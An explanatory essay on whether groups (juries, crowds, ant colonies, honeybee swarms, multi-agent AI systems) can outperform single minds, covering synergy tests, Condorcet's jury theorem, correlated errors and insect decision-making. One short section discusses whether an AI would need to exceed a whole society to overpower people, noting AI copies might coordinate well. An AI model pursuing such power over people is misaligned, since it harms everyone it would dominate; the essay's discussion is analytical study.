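# Collective and individual intelligence: whether swarms and societies can be smarter than single minds, and what that means for advanced AI

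## What it means for a group to be smarter than one mind

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, judged by what its members achieve together. The group can be an ant colony choosing a nest, a jury, a firm, a scientific field, or a set of computer programs that send each other messages. Whether such a group can be smarter than a single mind depends on whether it is compared with a typical member or its most gifted one, and on whether that member has the others' notes and as many hours as they had in total. The same group is often smarter by one of these comparisons but not by another.

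Most of the evidence comes from insects, people and, more recently, machines. Ants, honeybees and termites are eusocial, meaning they live in colonies where most members work and do not breed. People depend heavily on social learning, which is learning from others through teaching and imitation instead of by their own trial and error. An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser. Most of today's agents run on large language models, which learn by predicting text. An operator can run a thousand copies of one model at once.

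### Four tests

A group passes the average-member test, the easiest comparison, if it does better than a member picked at random would do alone. To pass the stricter best-member test, it must beat its best member working alone. Anyone who already knows who the best member is should care about the stricter test, because they could ask her instead of convening the group. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) calls these two kinds of success weak and strong synergy, and measures them by subtracting the members' mean score and the top member's score, respectively, from the group's score.

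Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla take a quiz of ten true-or-false questions, first alone and then as a team that answers by majority vote. Ana gets nine right, missing only question 10. Ben and Carla get six each, so the average is seven. Ben is right on questions 1 to 6, and Carla is right on 1 to 4, 7 and 8. On each of the first eight questions, at least one teammate agrees with Ana, so the team answers correctly. On question 9 the other two outvote her, and on question 10 all three are wrong. The team therefore scores eight, which is better than its average member but worse than Ana.

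Each member's score alone would not have been enough to predict this result. In every row of the table below, Ana is right on questions 1 to 9, and Ben and Carla still get six right each.

| Ben is right on | Carla is right on | Team's score | Against the average (7) | Against the best (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1–6 | 6 | fails | fails |
| 1–6 | 1–4, 7, 8 | 8 | passes | fails |
| 1–5, 10 | 1, 6–10 | 10 | passes | passes |

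Only the overlap between their mistakes changes. Mistakes that members share are correlated errors, and no amount of voting or averaging removes them.

Real groups tend to do better than a typical individual but worse than the best one. In the experiment behind *The Task Space*, a paper on team research, 1,231 people worked alone, in threes or in sixes on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. The researchers compared every group with a "nominal group", an equal number of people drawn at random from those who had worked alone. This accounts for group size, since the best of six people is usually better than the best of three even if nobody talks. The groups beat a random member of the nominal group in 93% of the conditions but its best member in only 26%. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. Groups beat the best member at constructing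 words but had no advantage at Whac-a-Mole, even over a random member.

A group can do worse than even its average member. Meslec and colleagues had 48 small groups of students rank 12 items by their usefulness after a plane crash in northern Canada. On average, the groups scored 0.2 points below their members' mean and 5.5 points below their best member.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) softens the best-member test by counting a team as strongly synergistic if it matches or exceeds its best member. A committee that finds its expert and copies her answer passes this version but fails the stricter one, which requires the group to do better than she did. Copying the expert is a skill that many groups lack, but the stricter test requires something that no member already had. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts the stricter version as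 a formal definition for societies of AI agents.

A group can beat its best member merely because its members know different things. The shared-knowledge test removes that advantage by giving the best member everything the group knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses puzzles that social psychologists call hidden profiles. In one, four people choose among three places of refuge. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one person knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream will release water in a minute. Together these facts rule out the bridge, though neither settles much alone. Two more private facts, about a supply truck and a fire,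 rule out the tunnel to East Town, so North Hill is the right answer.

On three puzzles of this kind, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%. People who had all the facts from the start and talked to nobody did better, at 60.4%. The gap was wider for AI agents on a set of 65 puzzles, where groups were right 30.1% of the time and a single agent with complete information was right 80.7% of the time. However, this comparison is only possible if one mind can take in everything the group knows, which is easy with eleven facts about an evacuation but impossible with the working knowledge of a hospital.

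The equal-resources test compares the group with one mind that has the same total time and resources. Six people who meet for an hour use six hours of thought, and perhaps one of them would have done as well with six hours to herself. In the quiz, Ana might have used two extra turns to catch her mistake on question 10. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) sets out this test for AI agents, whose resources can be measured: the text a model generates while reasoning, all the text it reads and writes, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. It credits communication for a group's advantage only when the group beats a baseline that had at least as much of every resource being compared.

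He applies it to results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a set of questions, one model that answered once was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated were right 71.5%, and a majority vote among five answers without debate was right 74.7%. The vote also used less computation than the debate, and its higher score shows that the debating agents' gain over a single answer need not have come from debate.

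It is hard to compare a group with a lone agent on equal terms. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) sets the same budget of thinking tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for a lone agent and for groups. In one comparison, agents working in sequence scored 46% to the lone agent's 33% at the smallest budget, but 51% to its 55% at a budget ten times larger. At the smallest budget, the agents in sequence wrote nearly four times as many visible words as the lone agent, so they may have done some of their thinking outside the budget.

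Nobody can run this test cleanly on people, because a person can't answer the same question five times without being influenced by earlier answers, but a model can. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's scheme, five copies of a model that vote without communicating count as a single agent using more samples, though most people would call them a group. For machines, the distinction between a group and one mind with more time therefore depends partly on how we choose to count.

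### Three ways that numbers help

Members can pool their judgments, as in the quiz. This works when they know something about the matter and their errors differ. If they talk instead of voting, each must also share what only they know, and the others must give it proper weight. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when everyone holds the same evidence, no exchange of messages can add information about the answer. Talk may still help, but only as a way of thinking longer about the same facts.

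At the opposite extreme, three people each see one fair coin toss, and the question is whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the tosses gives no information about the answer, but knowing all three determines it.

People are not good at sharing facts that only they know. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on discussion among AI agents, cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) in which groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone already had than on facts only one member had. Discussion can also amplify correlated errors when a member who is confidently wrong persuades others who would otherwise have voted the other way.

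A group can also divide the labour. This helps if the task splits into parts, the parts can be put back together, and communicating takes less effort than dividing the work saves. A task's parallelizability is how far it allows this. Digging a trench is far more parallelizable than writing a sonnet. The effort of communicating can grow quickly with group size. If every member reads every other member's message, a round of discussion takes 20 readings among five people and 90 among ten. In *The Task Space*, groups did better where a task had separate subtasks. They gained even more where an answer was easy to verify, because the whole group can then adopt one member's correct answer without arguing over it.

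The remaining source of gain is accumulation over time, in a group that may consist mostly of past generations. Cumulative culture is knowledge that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* gives four minimum requirements: someone changes a behaviour or a tool, others pick up the change by social learning, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats to produce further improvements. Copying must be good enough for improvements to outlast their inventors, but invention must also continue, because even perfect copying only preserves what a population already has.

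*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an AI Impacts essay on whether AI threatens human survival, illustrates the size of the effect by comparing a genius in the stone age with an average person in present-day America. The genius may struggle all day for a pot of water, while the average person can order drinks from across an ocean. Very little of this difference comes from the average person's own intelligence.

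The best-member test is hard to interpret because individuals also rely on knowledge accumulated by others. A physicist alone in a room still has algebra, printed tables and a decade of schooling. If she keeps all that, the test compares two ways of using the same inherited knowledge, and she may well beat a committee. Without it, she is closer to a stone-age genius, and almost any modern group would beat her. People who disagree about whether the group or the individual is the real source of human ability often differ only in how much inherited knowledge they let the individual keep.

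### Speed and reach

A group has more speed than its members if it solves problems sooner, or solves more of them in the same time. It has more reach if it solves problems that no member could solve at all. A group can have either one without the other. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues found that on complex tasks groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. This advantage disappeared on simple tasks. In a talk on this work, Duncan Watts, a co-author, described the groups' solutions as better than those of "all but the best individuals", so the groups gained time but still failed the best-member test on quality.

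On some tasks, adding minds also helps much less than speeding up one mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast enough single mind could do anything a comparable group can, even when the group benefits from diversity, since the one mind could try different approaches in turn.

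When there is a deadline, a group's speed lets it do things that one person cannot. A calculation that would take one person 500 years is impossible for that person, but a thousand people may finish it in six months if it splits cleanly. Cumulative culture extends what a group can do more directly. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes it as producing behaviours that no single human could invent, and it is not obvious that a longer life would let one person invent most of them.

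### Three questions about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as one person across most mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability across nearly all tasks. "Human ability" could mean the ability of one person or of a society, and the choice matters for three questions.

Writers disagree about whether an AI must outperform groups of people, or only individuals, to count as superintelligent. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require it to outperform large groups of human experts. They define a group's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of ideal size, so beating a poorly coordinated group is not enough. They also require the AI to work faster, finishing in perhaps a tenth of the time.

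Another question is whether an AI must be smarter than a society before it can start improving itself. If AI systems speed up AI research, the research yields better systems, which may speed it up again and could lead to a rapid rise in ability called an intelligence explosion. A whole civilization supplied the chips, mathematics and text that went into present AI. An AI would need to be very capable to replace all of that, but if it could build on it, as any new researcher does, it might only have to match the people who work on the next step.

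The last question is whether an AI must exceed a society to overpower people. AI Impacts argues that human power comes mainly from shared knowledge and coordination, so we should not expect a machine somewhat smarter than a person to outdo what a hundred thousand people did over several years in the Manhattan Project. In the same essay, however, AI Impacts guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and coordinating with each other, which makes the argument less reassuring. It is also unclear whether a model running in a hundred thousand copies should count as one mind in that comparison.

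## Juries, crowds and the ant colony as one organism, 1785 to 1912

The quiz team of Ana, Ben and Carla settled each answer by majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the *Essai*, a long book on how likely such a vote is to be correct. Small groups of officials and representatives made decisions for everyone else, and Condorcet thought a state should enforce only correct decisions. He therefore wanted to know how many people should decide, and by what margin.

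### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known result in the *Essai* is now called the jury theorem. It concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct, such as "guilty" and "innocent". As Barnett explains in *The French Connection* (2020), Condorcet first assumed that voters have equal insight, do not influence one another, and vote in good faith. Each voter then has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others.

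If an odd number n of people vote, and each is independently right with probability p, the probability that exactly k of them are right is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The majority is right when k is more than half of n, so its probability of being right is the sum of these terms from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648, or about 65%.

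| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

By Condorcet's theorem, if each voter's chance of being right, p, is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. Adding two voters to a jury of any odd size shows why. They can change the verdict only if it was decided by one vote and both side with the minority. At p = 0.6, both are right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so they are 2.25 times as likely to correct a wrong one-vote verdict as to overturn a right one. Right one-vote verdicts are 1.5 times as common as wrong ones, so overall, corrected verdicts outnumber wrongly overturned ones by 1.5 to 1.

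If p is below one half, the same argument shows that each added pair makes a correct majority less likely. Laplace drew this conclusion in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). If an assembly knows little about its subject, or if the truth goes against common prejudice, each member may be more likely to be wrong than right. The majority is then probably wrong too, and the risk grows with the size of the assembly.

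Accuracy can also improve slowly as a jury grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a jury of 101 has a 98% chance of reaching the correct majority decision. If each is right 51% of the time, the jury needs about 10,000 voters to do as well.

Condorcet also asked how far to trust a verdict once the count is known. If both options were equally likely beforehand, only the margin matters. The odds that the verdict is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin. At p = 0.6, a vote of 51 to 50 is right 60% of the time, no better than one voter. A margin of nine votes raises this to about 97%, whether the count is 10 to 1 or 55 to 46.

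Assuming equal insight makes the best-member test too easy, because the group has no best member to beat. Suppose instead that Ana is right 90% of the time and votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. Even if their mistakes are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the group would do better to ask Ana. It would take a few dozen such colleagues for the majority to do better than Ana alone; with forty, it is right about 92% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. If each newcomer is closer to random guessing than the last, a jury can even become steadily less accurate as it grows.

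### Galton's ox

More than a century later, the English statistician Francis Galton checked the guesses of a real crowd. At a livestock show in Plymouth, people paid sixpence for a ticket to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The organisers issued about 800 tickets, and Galton analysed 787 in *Vox Populi* (1907) after discarding the defective and illegible ones. The median, or middle guess, was 1,207 lb, which was 9 lb (0.8%) above the actual weight of 1,198 lb. Galton thought this result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than people might have expected.

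Most retellings use the mean, 1,197 lb, which Galton gave only three weeks later in a letter headed *The Ballot-Box* (1907). He preferred the median because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low, and because one wild guess hardly moves it. If ten jurors want to award £100 in damages and an eleventh wants £10,000, the median is £100 but the mean is £1,000.

Galton's published numbers contain small errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, rechecked the worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 lb and the weight of the ox 1,197 lb. The median was 11 lb too high, and the mean was exactly right.

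Even so, the crowd did not beat its best member. Exactly one competitor guessed 1,197 lb, the same as the mean. Galton's table of guesses implies that roughly one competitor in ten, or about 80 people, came at least as close as the median. The crowd's advantage was that nobody had to identify those people beforehand.

It is also unclear how ordinary this crowd was. In a letter printed above Galton's, a Cornish reader named Perry-Coste objected that most people who enter such contests are butchers, farmers and others who work with cattle. He knew of a butcher's son, not yet thirteen, who was already one of the best judges of weight in the district. If Perry-Coste was right, Galton had measured the judgment of experts, and his result gave little reason to trust the judgment of voters. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some guesses were very wild, but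 he admitted that he had no facts to test this. He suggested that future cards ask for the competitor's occupation.

### Why shared mistakes limit a crowd

Condorcet assumed that voters make independent mistakes, which real people rarely do. For numerical estimates, like those of the ox's weight, the effect of correlated errors is easy to calculate. Suppose n people each estimate a quantity, and over many questions each person's errors average zero and have variance s² (the average squared error). Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

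The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of size s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair. Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²]/n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The right-hand side also equals rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. As the crowd grows, (1 − r)s²/n shrinks towards zero, but rs² stays the same. Since the average of m independent judges would have a variance of s²/m, an unlimited crowd is only as accurate as 1/r independent judges, or ten judges when r = 0.1.

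| People in the crowd | Equivalent independent judges, r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

At r = 0.1, going from ten people to a hundred still helps, but the next 900 add less than one independent judge. A crowd can therefore gain more from one member who makes different errors than from many who make similar ones. Later work on diversity in groups took up this point, which also matters for juries made of identical AI copies. The formula also leaves out any bias that everyone has on every question, such as a habit of guessing low, which averaging doesn't reduce.

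The guesses for one ox are not enough to estimate r, the correlation between guessers' errors. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so if the 787 guessers were independent, their mean would typically miss the true weight by about 2 lb. If r were 0.1, the typical miss would be about 20 lb, but a mean equal to the true weight would still not be very surprising. To distinguish these two cases, Galton would have needed the cards from many shows, and he did ask the organisers of other shows to keep theirs.

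Votes have a similar limit. Suppose that in 80% of trials the evidence is sound and each juror is right 70% of the time, while in the other 20% a convincing witness lies and each juror is right only 20% of the time. Each juror is still right 60% of the time overall, as in the first table. Three jurors reach the right verdict 65% of the time and eleven reach it 74% of the time, so small juries do about as well as they would if jurors erred independently. But a jury of 101 is right only 80% of the time, compared with 98% for independent jurors. Adding more jurors does not help, because a jury that large already reaches the right verdict in nearly every trial with sound evidence and the wrong one in nearly every trial with a lying witness.

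A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't solve this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they have still heard the same witnesses, and they share a language, a set of concepts and perhaps a hot and noisy room. Discussion gives each juror more evidence, but it also makes their evidence more alike, which makes their mistakes more alike too.

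### The ant colony as an organism

Condorcet and Galton treated a group as a collection of separate judges. Other writers of Galton's time thought some groups were themselves living things. In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911), the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism. Biologists now call such a colony a superorganism.

Wheeler defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that feeds itself, reproduces, and protects itself and usually its offspring. An ant colony does all three. It also keeps its identity, since it normally resists merging with other colonies, and it has a typical adult size. Colonies of some species never exceed 50 or 100 ants, however much food they have.

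His main argument rests on a division of labour that colonies share with animals' bodies. In an animal, the germ cells (eggs and sperm) pass on heredity, while the rest of the body feeds and protects them. In a colony, the queen and the young males and females that will mate do the reproducing, and the mostly sterile workers do the other work. A new queen corresponds to a fertilized egg. She digs a nest alone and feeds her first young from her own fat and her now useless wing muscles. Those young become workers, which then feed her. A colony may last thirty or forty years, although its workers live for three or four at most, much as a body outlives most of its cells.

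Wheeler also described colonies that repair themselves. If an experimenter removes all the workers from a young colony, a well-fed queen can rear new ones. If the queen disappears, a worker will often develop ovaries and start laying, though she cannot mate and so cannot fully replace the queen. Repair can also go wrong. One beetle breeds inside the nests of a slave-making ant, and its larvae eat so many of the ants' young that the colony runs short of workers. The ants then try to turn larvae that would have become queens into workers, but they start too late and produce useless creatures halfway between the two.

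Some of the comparisons are looser. Wheeler himself pointed out that ants of two species can mix freely in one colony, which would be like shaking the cells of two animals together in a bottle.

No ant controls the colony, and the queen spends most of her life eating and laying eggs. The playwright Maurice Maeterlinck had credited bees with a "spirit of the hive" that regulates births and chooses the day of the swarm, and the biologist Hans Driesch had proposed that a non-physical agency, the entelechy, directs the growth of organisms. Wheeler rejected both ideas because neither helps anyone work out how the parts cooperate. He offered no mechanism of his own, but he thought colonies were a good place to look for one, since ants move about separately and are easier to watch than cells.

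### Durkheim on society and thought

Émile Durkheim, a French sociologist, went further in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912) and argued that logical thought comes from society. Philosophers had long disagreed about whether basic categories such as time, space, class and cause are present in every mind from the start or built by each person from experience. Durkheim traced them to group life. In his account, people learned to divide time by the calendar of their shared rites, and they first sorted plants and animals into classes on the model of their own clans. The idea of cause grew out of the power a gathered group has over its members.

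Durkheim granted that a person alone can feel time pass and notice that two things look alike. But sensations are private and fleeting, whereas a concept stays much the same from day to day and from one person to the next. Reasoning needs concepts, and he thought that only a society, working over many generations, could produce them.

The argument has a gap, because people can't model classes of animals on clans unless they can already tell that clans are classes. That ability can't come from the clans, so at least some logic has to come first. The objection doesn't rule out a more modest claim, that individuals do much of their reasoning with concepts they learned from others and would not have invented.

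### Pooling votes and being one organism

A group can pool judgments well without being an organism. Galton's competitors did not feed or defend one another, yet their average was accurate. Nor does an organism have to pool judgments. In Wheeler's account, the founding queen of an ant colony picks the nest site alone, and the colony stays there unless conditions turn bad. Being an organism also doesn't make a group cleverer than its members. Wheeler thought a colony's structure was very simple compared with a single ant's, and he likened the colony to a giant single-celled creature with the nest as its shell and the queen as its nucleus.

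Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't apply as it stands to an ant colony. The theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, so a jury works best when each voter ignores the others. A colony survives because its ants constantly respond to one another, which means that one ant's mistake can change what the next ant does.

Durkheim made a different claim, about how each member of a group thinks. If he was even partly right, a juror who votes in secret still thinks with concepts she got from her society. The other jurors got theirs from the same society. They need these concepts to reason about the case at all, but sharing them is one reason they make the same mistakes.

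## How insect colonies decide, 1959 to 2013

Wheeler called the ant colony an organism but left open how its parts cooperate. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé described one way, in termites. As Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella retell it in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (1999), termites start a nest by dropping pellets of earth at random. Where enough pellets lie close together, the heap prompts passing termites to add to it, and the heaps grow into pillars, arches and eventually a whole nest. Grassé named this stigmergy, which means coordination through traces in the environment.

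A termite therefore only has to respond to the earth in front of it, without a plan of the nest or any idea of what the others are doing. Dorigo and colleagues stress that the trace is a physical change in the surroundings, which only an animal that comes to the spot can detect. Because every worker reacts to what earlier workers did, a chance heap can become a pillar, and a chance lead for one option can become a decision, good or bad.

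### The double bridge

Around 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and colleagues in Belgium studied how Argentine ants choose between two routes by connecting a nest to a food source with a two-branched bridge. An ant lays pheromone, a scented chemical, as she walks, and she tends to take the branch that smells more strongly. Even when the branches were equally long, the ants usually settled on one. *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants* (von Thienen, 2016) reports that more than 80% of the ants took one branch in 10 of 26 trials and more than 80% took the other in 13, while three trials ended without a clear favourite.

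Deneubourg's group described the choice with a formula. If A ants have already used branch A and B ants have used branch B, the next ant takes branch A with probability

(k + A)ʰ / [(k + A)ʰ + (k + B)ʰ]

The counts stand in for the amounts of scent, assuming that hardly any evaporates during an experiment of about an hour. A larger k means that more ants must pass before the scent has much effect, and a larger h means that ants favour the stronger trail more sharply. Simulations matched the behaviour of real ants when k was about 20 and h about 2.

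With those values, the first ant chooses at random. If she takes branch A, the second follows her with probability 21²/(21² + 20²) = 441/841, or 52%. After a hundred crossings split 60 to 40 in favor of A, the next ant takes A with probability 80²/(80² + 60²) = 64%. This is more than A's 60% share so far, so the lead tends to widen. At 80 to 20, the probability is 86%.

The table shows the next ant's chance of taking branch A when 60% of the earlier ants did.

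| Ants that have crossed | Chance if h = 2 | Chance if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 52% |
| 40 | 60% | 55% |
| 100 | 64% | 57% |
| 400 | 68% | 59% |

When h is 2, a lead among the first few ants has little effect, but after about forty crossings it becomes self-reinforcing. When h is 1, the chance never reaches 60%, so leads don't grow and the ants stay divided between the branches.

Goss and colleagues then made one branch twice as long as the other. In 13 of 14 trials, more than 80% of the ants took the short one. No ant had to measure or compare the branches, because ants that set out along the short branch reach the food first, and when they turn round, only the short branch has scent at the food end. If ten ants have arrived by the short branch and none by the long one, an ant starting for home takes the short branch with probability 30²/(30² + 20²) = 69%, and marks it again on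 the way.

This depends on both branches being open from the start. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) reports 18 further trials in which the colony got the short branch 30 minutes after the long one. Most colonies kept using the long branch, so a single ant that could time both walks would have done better. If 100 ants had already marked the long branch, the formula gives the next ant only a 2.7% chance of trying the short one. The pheromone decays slowly, and every ant that passes renews it.

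The formula describes the colony's behaviour well, but probably not that of individual ants. For *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)* (2012), Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues filmed ants exploring an empty arena and estimated the scent at each point from the number of ants that had passed. Over about 600,000 tracking events, the ants turned towards the side with more scent by an angle proportional to (L − R)/(L + R), where L and R are the amounts of scent on the left and right. The largest average turn was about 35 degrees, so a 60–40 difference would turn an ant by about 7 degrees.

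A proportional response like this corresponds to h = 1, which should leave the ants divided. Perna and colleagues resolved the contradiction by including the randomness in an ant's walk. As she approaches the fork, the pull of the stronger side adds up with every step, while her random turns partly cancel. If the pull moves her average arrival point by half a standard deviation of the random part, she ends up on the stronger side 69% of the time. In simulations of ants that followed the proportional rule, about 70% settled on one branch, because many weak turns together produced a sharp preference.

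von Thienen raised a further problem. The Belgian group had chosen k and h to fit the bridge results, so the fit was weak evidence that ants follow the formula. He and his colleagues measured how ants respond to known amounts of pheromone, and with the measured values the formula no longer reproduced the experiments. A different response curve, taken from research on the senses, did. Feedback through scent still explains how the colony finds the short branch, but k = 20 and h = 2 are not measurements of anything in an ant.

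### From ants to an algorithm

In 1991 Marco Dorigo and colleagues began using simulated ants to solve problems, a method now called ant colony optimization. Their standard test was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once.

Each simulated ant builds a complete tour, choosing its next city partly at random but favouring links that are short and carry a lot of artificial pheromone. It then adds pheromone to every link it used, in an amount inversely proportional to the length of the tour, so the links in a 100 km tour get 25% more than those in a 125 km tour. The program evaporates a fixed share of all pheromone, often half, before sending out the ants again. At that rate, a link that no ant uses for ten rounds keeps less than 0.1% of its pheromone. Real pheromone lasts much longer, but programmers speed up the evaporation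 to keep the program from getting stuck as the colonies did on the long branch.

The simplest version does badly on large problems. According to Bonabeau and colleagues, versions that also tried small changes to each finished tour were competitive with the best general-purpose methods of 2000. They did less well on problems generated at random, where so many links are equally likely to belong to a good tour that pheromone can't be used to tell them apart.

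### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

In late spring the queen and about half the workers leave a strong honeybee colony to found a new one. Up to 10,000 bees hang from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a home, ideally a cavity of more than 20 litres with a small entrance well above the ground. Martin Lindauer, a German zoologist, worked out in the 1950s that the scouts report what they find by dancing. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described a decade of their own experiments on this search in American Scientist in 2006.

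A scout who has found a cavity returns to the cluster and does a waggle dance. She runs forward while shaking her body from side to side, circles back, and repeats the run. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site, and its duration indicates the distance. She dances more circuits for a better site, and her first dance for an excellent one may contain 100 or more. Other scouts follow the dance, fly out to inspect the site themselves, and may then dance for it too.

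Small differences in dancing can therefore compound. Suppose two sites start with equal numbers of supporters, and support for the first grows by 50% an hour while support for the second grows by 25%. After eight hours, the first site has more than four times as many supporters as the second.

A scout also dances less each time she comes back from the same site, even a good one, and eventually stops. A site loses support unless new visitors keep approving of it, so being found early isn't enough to keep it in the lead. In one swarm that Seeley's group filmed in July 1997, scouts reported 11 sites during about 16 hours of dancing spread over three days. No site dominated in the first half of that time, but in the last few hours every dancer advertised the same one.

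Scouts also interrupt each other's dances. *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley et al., 2011) describes the stop signal, in which a scout butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. One signal seldom has an immediate effect, but several together do. Dancers stopped an average of 36 seconds after the signals began.

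To find out which scouts were stopping which dancers, the researchers took two swarms to an island with no natural cavities and offered each a pair of identical nest boxes. They painted visitors to one box pink and visitors to the other yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. After the choice, the numbers were 185 and 210, so the scouts were now stopping dancers of both colours. This probably helps bring all the scouts back to the cluster before it flies.

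Because the early stop signals go to rivals, they widen the lead of the site with more support. Suppose 30 scouts support one site and 20 support another, and each sends one stop signal. If the signals go to dancers at random, both groups receive an average of one per bee. If they go only to the other side, the larger group receives 20 signals, or 0.67 per bee, while the smaller receives 30, or 1.5 per bee. The smaller group then shrinks faster, sends fewer signals, and falls further behind. In a mathematical model by Seeley and colleagues, this can break a deadlock between equally good sites.

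A swarm can leave before all its scouts agree. On the same island, earlier swarms often took off while bees were still dancing strongly for two boxes. The swarms began to prepare for flight once 15 or more scouts were at one box together, which meant about 150 were visiting it overall. Seeley, Visscher and Passino suspected that this number, a quorum, triggered the departure. To test this, they placed five good boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out and no box filled up quickly. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave after discovering the boxes, compared with 196 minutes when they found a single box.

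Scouts that have met a quorum go back and make a piping sound, which stimulates the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Warming up usually takes an hour or more, during which the remaining dancers generally come to agree.

The method is accurate as well as quick. When the researchers offered swarms four mediocre boxes of 15 litres and one excellent box of 40, nearly all chose the large one, although the scouts never found it first. In the late bridge experiment, ant colonies failed to switch to a better option that appeared after a worse one. Bees can probably switch because scouts dance more for a better site and support for the old site fades.

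### Swarms and brains

Seeley and colleagues noticed that a swarm decides in much the same way as the brain does in Usher and McClelland's standard model. Suppose a monkey has to judge whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. In the model, one population of neurons becomes more active with each bit of evidence for "left", and another with each bit for "right". The activity leaks away without fresh evidence, and each population inhibits the other. The monkey responds when one of them reaches a threshold. In a swarm, the scouts correspond to the neurons, the fading of their dances to the leak, their stop signals to the inhibition, and the quorum to the threshold.

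In the University of Bristol's *House-hunting honey bees shed light*, the researchers suggest that this is more than a coincidence, and that both systems evolved the same organization because it makes decisions highly reliable. However, they compared a swarm with a model of only one kind of decision, so a swarm may not resemble a brain in other ways. Their parts are also very different, since a scout can judge a cavity by herself but a neuron cannot judge anything the monkey sees.

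In *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023) make the much broader argument that intelligence always comes from a group whose members interact and organize themselves in ways that benefit the group. On this view, a human brain is a collective whose members have become exceptionally dependent on one another, and there may be no such thing as individual intelligence.

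Falandays and colleagues argue that neurons still compete, in response to the objection that brains evolved to be so well integrated that it now makes more sense to treat each one as a single unit. A developing brain produces too many neurons and prunes them according to the input they win, and in an adult brain rival populations of neurons suppress one another. They also point out that brain regions form temporary networks for each task without a controller to select them. A controller would already have to understand the task, and that understanding would then need to be explained.

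Their last argument concerns memory and perception. In rodents that had mastered a maze, the responses of individual neurons changed greatly from day to day, although the animals ran the maze as well as ever. If the brain were a computer reading stored symbols, one might instead expect a given neuron to keep the same meaning.

These are good arguments against a little executive inside the head, but weaker ones against individual intelligence. Engineers can build a computer from competing parts with no master component, and it is still one computer. A pattern across many neurons might also stay stable while single neurons change. The thesis that every mind is a collective of cells places an ant and her colony on the same scale, but it doesn't predict whether a hundred ants choose a nest better than one ant does.

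### Colonies against lone ants

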